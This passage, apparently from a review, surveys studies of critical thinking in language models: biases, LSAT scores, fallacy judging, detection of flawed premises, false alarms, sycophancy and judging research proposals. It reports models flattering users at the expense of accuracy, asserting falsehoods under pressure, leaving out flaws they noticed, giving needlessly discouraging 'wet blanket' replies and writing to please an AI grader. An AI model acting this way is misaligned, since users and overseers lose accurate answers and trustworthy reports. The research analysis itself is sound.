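The early results on reflection problems are now mainly of historical interest. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) found that GPT-3 made the same intuitive errors as people, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* compared people with OpenAI's models on newly worded problems. The oldest models gave no sensible answers, the middle generation gave the tempting wrong ones, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 were retested a few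 months later, their scores had changed, sometimes for the worse.

Other early work was less favourable to GPT-4. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman with activist views and often judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is an error, called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 made this kind of error about as often as people. The study that retested GPT-4 had also used versions of the Linda problem but found the opposite. Different wording or different versions of GPT-4 might explain the conflict.

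Models can pass reflection problems and still get similar trick questions wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) covers 20 kinds of trick question, including one in which the obvious answer overlooks a physical requirement. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away needs to bring the car. Eight models, some of them older and smaller, averaged 40% on questions of this kind.

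Developers now train many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one might expect this to remove biases that come from hasty judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the idea on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He used 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score was

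*s* = *k* × (μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the detail, *n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction usual for people. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 4 to 6 in that direction, *s* is 0.2.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their ordinary counterparts, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. But reasoning length varied less than intended, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

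Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, biased the models in the same direction as people. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but five is too few for a significant result. Kraishan didn't test people, so the study can't show whether the models are more or less biased than managers.

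Longer reasoning seems to help more when an answer follows from stated rules. *DERELAB* (2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning models clearly beat ordinary ones, but all of them did worst at deciding whether a new fact strengthened a conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

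*DERELAB* also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in most of the models it tested. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no evidence of it on Wason's selection task, in which people choose the cards that could prove a rule false. A model may well show the bias when updating a belief but not when choosing cards, since these are different tasks.

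In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether fewer biases are always an improvement, arguing that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that whether one counts as an error depends on the situation. This objection has some merit for framing and loss aversion, where people's preferences play a part, but not for the bat-and-ball problem, which has one correct answer.

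### Recent comparisons with people

Language models score highest on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which mostly tests the ability to find assumptions and flaws in short arguments and draw inferences from them. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the 77 questions of the April 2025 test. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all of them correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still earns the top score of 180. The median among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 163, better than 88% of test-takers.

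The perfect score involved some luck, because Kimi K2 Thinking missed one question with a second prompt and three with a third. But five of the eight models answered more than 97% of 1,037 older questions correctly, so their general level of performance isn't in doubt. When Ku turned off the reasoning phase, GPT-5 fell from 76 correct answers to 72 and Claude Opus 4 from 76 to 70. The human figures are the test's published norms, which come from people working under a time limit, while the models received one question at a time.

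Studies that tested their own participants give a more mixed picture. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people beat the models on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, but the models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The better models scored higher than people on measures of critical thinking dispositions. Some of these measures are self-rating questionnaires, so a model can score well by describing itself as open-minded.

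In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) compared 507 human answers with 1,521 from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat people on a deduction task with explicit rules. On tasks about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, they made errors similar to people's. The results also varied by language. Grander and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of bias in language models and report that only two tested their own human participants, while most of the others compared the models with published findings.

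In the most direct test of judging arguments, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026, *Label Over Logic?*) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together, while others saw no label. Three language models rated the same comments.

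| Who rated the comments | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People who read "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 average covers all participants, whose ratings of sound comments hardly differed by label. Nahar and colleagues stress that the labels swayed people but not the models, and that the models were stricter about fallacies. Without a label, though, people separated sound comments from fallacious ones more sharply than any of the three models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strict with the sound comments too. The gaps between ratings should be read cautiously, because a judge who uses only the middle of the scale will show a small gap even after ranking every comment correctly.

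People were more lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. The models were more confident than people whether or not a comment contained a fallacy.

An essay exam is a harder test because it offers no answer options or rating scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed Thai bar-exam essays by eight models with essays by 42 students and did not tell the markers which essays the models wrote. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04, a gap of less than a quarter of the standard deviation in either group. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, one point below the best student. Five models scored no higher than the median student.

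One question required recognizing that the rules for how partners run a firm together don't determine what the firm owes outsiders. Three models scored 0 or 1 on it. The exam also requires knowledge of Thai law, so it measures more than critical thinking.

The largest comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how closely models' average answers match people's. It tested 50 models on 258 published common-sense reasoning experiments, many of which have no correct answer. The best model explained 59% of the variation in people's answers to text experiments, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. This shows that models and people answer differently, but not which of them reasons better.

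### Where the errors fall

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, combined 33 existing collections into 46 tasks, grouped into five skills. Most scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of arguments contains 16 fallacies, and a model flags ten arguments, eight of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

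The best of the eleven models, GPT-4.1, scored 0.66 at identifying an argument's perspective (for example, which side it takes), 0.60 at finding the parts of an argument and 0.56 at argument reasoning, which includes spotting fallacies. It scored lowest, 0.48, at judging an argument's quality. This was the hardest skill for the models generally, and larger models were only slightly better at it. GPT-4.1 also scored 0.87 for writing arguments, but that score measures how similar its text is to a reference answer. Leaving it out lowers its overall average from 0.63 to 0.57.

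*ArgBench* gives no human scores, so it doesn't show whether a person would do better than 0.48. People also disagree about the quality of arguments, which limits how well anyone can match the labels. GPT-4.1 and the ten open-weight models are well behind current models.

Some of the errors language models make resemble human ones. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems that should tempt people into a particular fallacy. In one example of such a fallacy, people are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while the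 statement about John is the true one.

The 38 models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average. Models with higher general capability, measured by users' votes, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts for people (a modest correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, removed many of the fallacies, including half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt even with the premises in their original order.

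The researchers kept only problems that the theory says will mislead people, so the 40.6% does not measure reasoning in general. The human results used for comparison are also predicted from theory, since no people answered the 383 problems.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined how models check a scientific claim against evidence. In a hypothetical trial, a drug lowered blood pressure by 10 points on average and a placebo lowered it by 4. The figures were 14 and 2 for men, and 6 and 6 for women. Someone claims that the drug worked better than the placebo overall and in both sexes. The first part is true and easy to find, but a reader has to compare the two figures for women to see that the second part is false.

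Liu and colleagues built about 200 false claims of this sort for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. All eight commercial models caught fewer of them than of ordinary false claims, in which the most prominent part is wrong. The gap was often widest on charts:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a true prominent part rejected |
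|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look much more careful than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they rejected nearly half the true claims. Stricter instructions moved Gemini towards Claude's balance of errors, which suggests that the two differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim. Pointing out the relevant facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how they were related did. The models could find the figures for women but often failed to combine them. The comparison is only between models, so it doesn't show how often a hurried journal referee would make the same mistake.

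### What could inflate the scores

A model may have seen the questions during training. The bat-and-ball problem appears on many web pages, which is why *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires new reflection problems to differ substantially from published ones. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) checked for this problem in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge more than critical thinking. A web search found both the wording and the answer for 13.8% of the 513 questions they sampled. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions and gave both versions to six models. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions, and 54.5% when the rewording also described people and things indirectly instead of naming them.

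This is weak evidence that memorisation raises scores:

- The effect varied widely. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B lost almost 14 points on reworded questions, while GPT-4o gained 9.
- GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have helped it and confused the others. An indirect description can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen the original.
- DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ku found that it answered 98% of the older LSAT questions correctly, so a fault in the test procedure seems likely.
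- The paper gives the average drop for indirect wording as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another.

Reddy M and Karmakar also hid words in the questions and found that most models could often fill them in. They interpreted this as a sign of memorisation, but language models learn to fill in likely words in any text. Without a comparison on questions that the models can't have seen, the result is weak evidence of memorisation.

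Ku's test of memorisation is much better because it uses the April 2025 LSAT, which is newer than the training data of all eight models. The six strongest models scored within three points of their results on older questions, which they could have seen. With only 77 new questions, the test could miss a small effect of memorisation, but memorised answers can't account for scores near 100%. The models have probably seen many LSAT questions of the same types, but so have people who prepare for the exam.

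Essay tests have no answer key to memorise, but their scores depend on the marker. Peczuh and colleagues trained graduate students to score schoolchildren's essays for six critical thinking skills, and accepted an agreement of 0.6 between markers instead of the usual 0.8. When marking leaves that much room for judgement, fluent prose can raise the score. Suppose a second candidate answers the letter about the high street with four graceful paragraphs on balancing commerce and public space, as a language model easily could. The reply praises the writer's passion and calls for wider consultation but identifies no fault, so it should get nothing for any of the three arguments. A tired marker might still give it more than the blunt reply that scored 5.

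Automatic marking has a similar weakness. In *ArgBench*, counterarguments by a version of Mistral-22b trained for the task scored 0.83 for similarity to the reference text, but human raters gave them only 2.67 out of 5 for relevance. Markers who look for a precise legal point may be harder to impress, since three models scored almost nothing on the partnership question in the Thai bar exam. Interpreting an essay score, such as that of OpenAI's o1-preview on the Ennis-Weir test, requires knowing whether the markers worked from a list of faults and whether they knew that a machine had written the essay.

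Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, are easy to mark fairly, but candidates do not have to think of the objections themselves. An LSAT-style question about the high street might offer five possible criticisms of the writer's reasoning, one of which is that takings also rose in towns that kept their cars. A candidate who would never have thought of this can still recognise that it is relevant. High LSAT scores therefore show that models can identify the right objection when it is in front of them, which is only part of what the resident needed when the council announced its 20% cut in traffic.

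The Ennis-Weir test comes closer, because candidates have to find a letter's faults themselves. But its instructions are to judge the letter, so even a full score would not show whether a model would point out the faults if the writer asked only for help with spelling.

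## Do language models challenge a false claim when nobody asks them to?

Suppose someone asks a model to correct only the spelling in a letter, and the letter says that traffic fell by 20%, from 10,000 vehicles a day to 8,500, which is actually a 15% fall. A careful friend would fix the spelling and also mention the wrong figure. Doing that unasked takes both the skill to find the mistake and the habit of using that skill, which is called the disposition.

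### Three versions of one problem

Researchers can separate skill from habit by giving a model the same problem in three versions. With the traffic figures, they might be:

1. **Intact.** "Traffic fell by 20%, from 10,000 vehicles a day to 8,000. Write a sentence about this for our newsletter."
2. **Flawed.** The same request, with 8,500 in place of 8,000.
3. **Flawed, with an instruction.** The request with 8,500, followed by "Check the figures before you answer."

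Suppose a researcher writes 100 such problems, and a model points out the flaw in 25 of them without the instruction and 80 with it. The 80 measures skill. The gap of 55 measures the missing disposition, since the model can find those flaws but doesn't mention them unless told to look. Without the instruction, it used its skill on 25 of 80 occasions, or 31%. This percentage is often more informative than the gap, because a model that couldn't find any flaws would have a gap of zero. The test also needs the intact version, because a model that objected to everything would catch every flaw too.

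Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, applied this design to programming. They had GPT-4o introduce flaws into 600 problems from two standard collections in three ways. It deleted a random detail, deleted an important condition, or inserted a comment or hint that contradicted what the program should do. Fifteen models answered the resulting 1,800 problems with and without an instruction to check. The last column of the table divides the first rate by the second.

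| Model | Flaws reported unasked | Flaws reported when told to check | Share of skill used |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32% | 49% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% | 74% |
| Average of all 15 | 28% | 65% | 44% |

All 15 models reported more flaws when told to check for them. GPT-4.1 was the best model with that instruction but among the weaker ones without it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the smallest gap between the two conditions, but only because it missed half the flaws even when told to check.

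Two thirds of the flaws are deleted details, which a programmer might reasonably fill in without comment. But the gap also appears on the inserted falsehoods alone, where GPT-4.1 went from 29% to 86% once told to check. A more serious weakness is that Li and colleagues used the intact problems to compare answer length and don't report how often models objected to them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models objecting more often to every problem, flawed or not.

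*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), by an overlapping team, also tested 15 models and found that most relied heavily on explicit instructions to look for errors. The models detected direct contradictions more easily than complex or procedural errors, and those that reasoned better were not consistently better at criticism.

### Flawed requests to newer models

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 newer models on requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each of the 4,623 requests contained one flaw and came with facts about the user and the available items. In one request, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size. Nobody told the models to look for problems.

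On average the models pointed out the flaw in 51.5% of requests. Two older Llama models, at about 20% each, pulled this down, and the other nine averaged 58%. The leaders were almost level, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.0%, GPT-5.5 at 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 58.0%. When a model did point out a flaw, it usually identified the cause correctly (0.84 out of 1) and handled it well (0.79), for instance by asking a question or offering a workable alternative. Chen and colleagues combine the three measures in one score:

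score = *D* × 2*LS* / (*L* + *S*)

Here *D* is the detection rate, *L* is the quality of the diagnosis and *S* is the quality of the handling. For GPT-5.5 these are 0.60, 0.92 and 0.83, which gives an overall score of 0.52. Catching every flaw, with the same quality of diagnosis and handling, would have raised the score to 0.87, while perfect diagnosis and handling of the flaws it caught would have raised it only to 0.60. Most of the loss therefore comes from flaws that the reply never mentions.

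How often models objected depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They objected to 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information, 67% of those that asked for something unsafe or beyond the system's abilities, and 63% of those that contradicted themselves or the facts supplied, but only 10% of those that left out something needed for the recommendation. Excluding this last group raises the average from 52% to about 68%.

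Whether the last group belongs in the test is debatable. In one example, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and says it must hold the user's weight and the plates. The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. Under the benchmark, the model should notice that the user named no weight, but a sensible shop assistant might simply recommend the 600-pound bench. The 63% for contradictions is the better estimate of how often these models challenge a false claim.

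Seven of the models also write out their reasoning before replying. When they mentioned the flaw in that reasoning, they left it out of the final reply 27% of the time. They had already found the problem in those cases, so being better at finding flaws would not have helped. Some of the omissions were probably sensible, because the omission rate was 73% for requests with missing details and 23% for contradictions.

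### When going along is reasonable

A model that accepts a premise isn't always failing to think critically. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) attached an unsupported premise to arithmetic word problems and varied only whether the premise was useful. One problem gave a quantity, 14, but no price. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42.

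Four small models objected to usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than to useless ones. Madiraju doesn't conclude that the models failed a check, because nobody had asked for one. A user who says "given that each costs $3" is entitled to set the price, and a listener in ordinary conversation would accept it. Accepting the price becomes dangerous when it comes from a web page or another program and the user never sees it.

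This objection applies to some benchmark items more than others. The newsletter sentence about traffic contradicts its own figures, so it is false however the request is read, whereas a made-up price doesn't contradict anything. Tests that mix the two kinds of premise will make models look more gullible than they are.

### Results for frontier models

Leading models now differ widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. The model-ranking site Arena reports results on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three AI judges decide whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly questions it or answers it as if it were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Longer reasoning didn't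 reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse.

These differences are hard to reconcile with RPCBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of each other. Response style may be part of the explanation. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark's method, argues that the scoring heavily rewards clear refusals to engage, so a model loses marks if it sees the problem but still tries to be useful. Arena doesn't mention including any sound questions among the nonsense ones, and a 91% rejection rate would be less impressive from a model that also rejected unusual but sensible questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, though its vote counted for only a third of the score.

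Anthropic used a more careful design to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Testers invented concepts, theories and pieces of research, then asked a direct question about whether each one exists and an indirect question that assumes it does, such as "How is X typically applied?" Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it denies that X exists when asked directly but answers the indirect question as if X were real. This excludes cases where the model doesn't know that X is made up, because its direct answer shows that it can reject the claim.

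*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the previous version. So even a leading model in spring 2026 sometimes went along with a made-up claim that it would have rejected if asked outright. The figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models and include no competitors.

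### False alarms

When nobody tells models to check a request, nearly all their mistakes come from accepting flawed requests rather than objecting to sound ones. Chen and colleagues found that their 11 models objected to 49% of flawed requests but only 0.55% of 400 intact ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the same pattern in a much weaker model, a small one that runs on users' own devices. It made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound ones.

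Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared plain answering with several methods that try to correct this by making a model look for false assumptions first. Methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search raised acceptance of true assumptions to 76% on a different set of questions, about facts from Wikidata, but didn't help on the cancer questions.

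Which method is better depends on how often users are wrong. The researchers examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found that about 13 rested on a false assumption. They then weighted the scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × *F* + 0.87 × *T*

*F* is the average score, from 1 to 5, on questions with a false assumption, and *T* is the average on sound questions. Suppose plain answering scores 2.0 and 4.8, and a suspicious method scores 4.5 and 3.5. Plain answering then scores higher overall, 4.4 to 3.6. With these made-up scores, the suspicious method would score higher only if more than about a third of questions contained a false assumption. In the real data, plain answering had the best overall score. The researchers add that false assumptions could be more common in questions about medicine or law, where the public knows less, and a missed error there may also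 do more harm than a needless correction.

A simple instruction can increase both kinds of error. When Madiraju told one small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%, and its correct rejections of contradictory ones fell from 30% to 5%.

Models sometimes lack the skill to spot a false claim, not just the habit of checking for one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) took 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption, and asked several models whether each question was sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84, so it judged nearly all the questions sound. The false assumptions in everyday questions are subtler than a planted contradiction, and telling a model to check for them can't make up for facts it doesn't know.

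### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can produce it in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices.
3. They train the language model to write replies that score highly.

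Raters may prefer an agreeable reply because they share the user's mistake, can't check the facts or find a correction unpleasant. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that a reply was more likely to win such comparisons if it matched the user's views. In a common version of step 2, the probability that raters choose reply A over reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If raters pick the agreeable reply 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Step 3 can turn that small preference into a strong habit. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, and in the ideal case training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A model that started out agreeing half the time would then agree 60% of the time if β is 1, but 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

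In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users had found excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Recent measurements show uneven improvement. The MASK benchmark tests whether pressure can make a model state what it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports MASK honesty rates of 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent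 Claude models. When instructed to assert a falsehood that it judged fairly harmless, it was more willing to do so.

Sycophancy is probably not the only reason models leave false claims unchallenged. In the text from a model's first stage of training, an answer follows a question far more often than an objection does, so models may pick up some of the habit before human raters are involved. Madiraju's results suggest another cause, since the $3 price was no more flattering to the user than Jones's birthplace. The tests in this section measure how often models go along with a false premise, but not how much each cause contributes.

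### Confidence in wrong answers

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a second version with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked important but didn't change the correct answer. The test therefore measures whether a model can work out what to ignore, not whether it challenges a false claim.

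The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points from 59%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason at length. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

Akimitsu measured confidence indirectly, by having each model rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation, without solving it. Accuracy fell from 67% to 49% among the quarter of cases that models rated easiest, and from 38% to 32% among the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because in 42% of the hardest cases the model never solved even the intact version, so the passage could not lower its accuracy. When Akimitsu left out the cases that models rarely solved, the link between easy ratings and larger drops in accuracy was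 no longer statistically significant.

The title's claim that models became more confident has even less support. The models rated problems with the added passage 0.18 points easier on the 10-point scale, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. A difficulty rating also doesn't measure confidence in a particular answer.

When Akimitsu asked for explanations on the exam, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 86% of replies without the passage and 85% with it. A reader who checks only that the reasoning is consistent with the answer would therefore notice almost nothing wrong, even when the answer is incorrect. Stated confidence may not help either, since the small model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was close to 100% confident on factual questions almost regardless of whether it was right.

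### How people would do

The coding study, RPCBench and the economics exam compare models only with other models, so they can't show whether a detection rate of 58% or 63% is better or worse than a person's. People also miss planted errors. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. This is very close to Anthropic's test, in which a model goes along with a claim it would reject if asked directly.

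A direct comparison of people and models would need different people for each version of a problem, because anyone who has just been told to check will stay suspicious afterwards, whereas a model can start each conversation afresh. For the coding problems, the participants would need to be working programmers who believe that a client wrote the faulty specification and who have an ordinary deadline.

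## Can AI tell good ideas from bad ones?

A person who has ten ideas usually has one or two good ones, so creative work depends on choosing among them. Huang and colleagues find that the main theories of creative thinking share three core operations: retrieving associations, controlling attention and repeatedly evaluating ideas against the demands of the task. This evaluation is also critical thinking, because someone who decides that an idea deserves six months of work has accepted the claim that it will probably succeed.

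A claim that an idea is good is harder to check than a factual claim, because nobody has tried the idea yet. Researchers can compare a model's verdict with expert opinion, or carry out the idea and look at the result. Two Anthropic studies from August 2026 each used one of these methods, and the models did much better in the study that compared their verdicts with results.

### Methods with a score, proposals without one

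In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure could be measured, so it was clear whether a method reduced it. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's, because comparing best methods favors whoever makes more attempts.

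Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on AI safety proposals that nobody had carried out. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 human-written proposals from an Anthropic fellowship and worked out questions that might have prompted them. The team discarded poor questions, added some of its own and ended up with 45.
2. The same model wrote new proposals in answer to the questions and helped to screen them, leaving three per question, or 135 in all.
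3. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, and revised their scores after discussing them.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence about both. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

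This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and the researcher's preference counts as the correct answer for each pair. A model receives both proposals, the scoring guide and some background on the researchers, then estimates the probability that the first proposal got the higher score. Baig and colleagues average the estimates from both orders, since swapping the proposals changed the estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

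The estimate of how well people would do comes from scores that researchers gave the same proposals without having discussed them with the person who set the answer. These scores gave the same winner 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%, and the average was 52%.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang's November 2026 post, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

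### What 92 pairs can show

Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would get 50% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

so about 95% of coin-flippers would score between 40% and 60%. Nearly all the models fall inside that range. Among 19 independent coin-flippers, the best would typically score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. The models' scores also have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 that guessing would produce. None of this proves that the models were guessing, because a model with a true accuracy of 57% would often get the same score. But it makes the ranking of the models close to meaningless.

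The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger. Fable 5 trails the human estimate by 17 points, about two and a half times the standard error if the pairs are independent. But some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, the best model probably trails the human estimate, and the average model almost certainly does.

Some of Fable 5's results also suggest real ability. It scored 48% at the lowest reasoning effort and 60% at the highest, and only 46% when it didn't receive the scoring guide. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would be hard to achieve by luck. Given the overall 60%, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right.

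In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. The models and the researchers had the same scoring guide, which instructed them not to do this. The models based their justifications on the question in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though with 18 pairs that is only about three more correct answers per model. A habit of following requests closely would explain this pattern, and would make a model a poor judge of whether a request was worth answering.

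The rerun has the same statistical problem, so three new scores can't show that models are getting worse at judging research. A model that reliably scored far below 50% would have to be detecting some difference between good and bad research but choosing the worse. Training that rewards the wrong qualities could cause this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what a user wanted. That is an impression from use, not a measurement.

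### Are experts' preferences the right standard?

Baig and colleagues chose human preferences because much of AI safety research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so experiments can't settle whether a proposal is good. They also argue that a model that predicted experts' opinions well could stand in for colleagues' feedback. This argument is reasonable if the experts know which proposals are good, but the study's data give some reason to doubt that they do.

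Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% among strongly confident researchers but lowered it among the rest. The 77% therefore applies to strongly confident researchers judging clear cases after discussion, and a researcher reading two proposals alone might do little better than the models. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. The models had no discussion, although more reasoning may partly make up for that.

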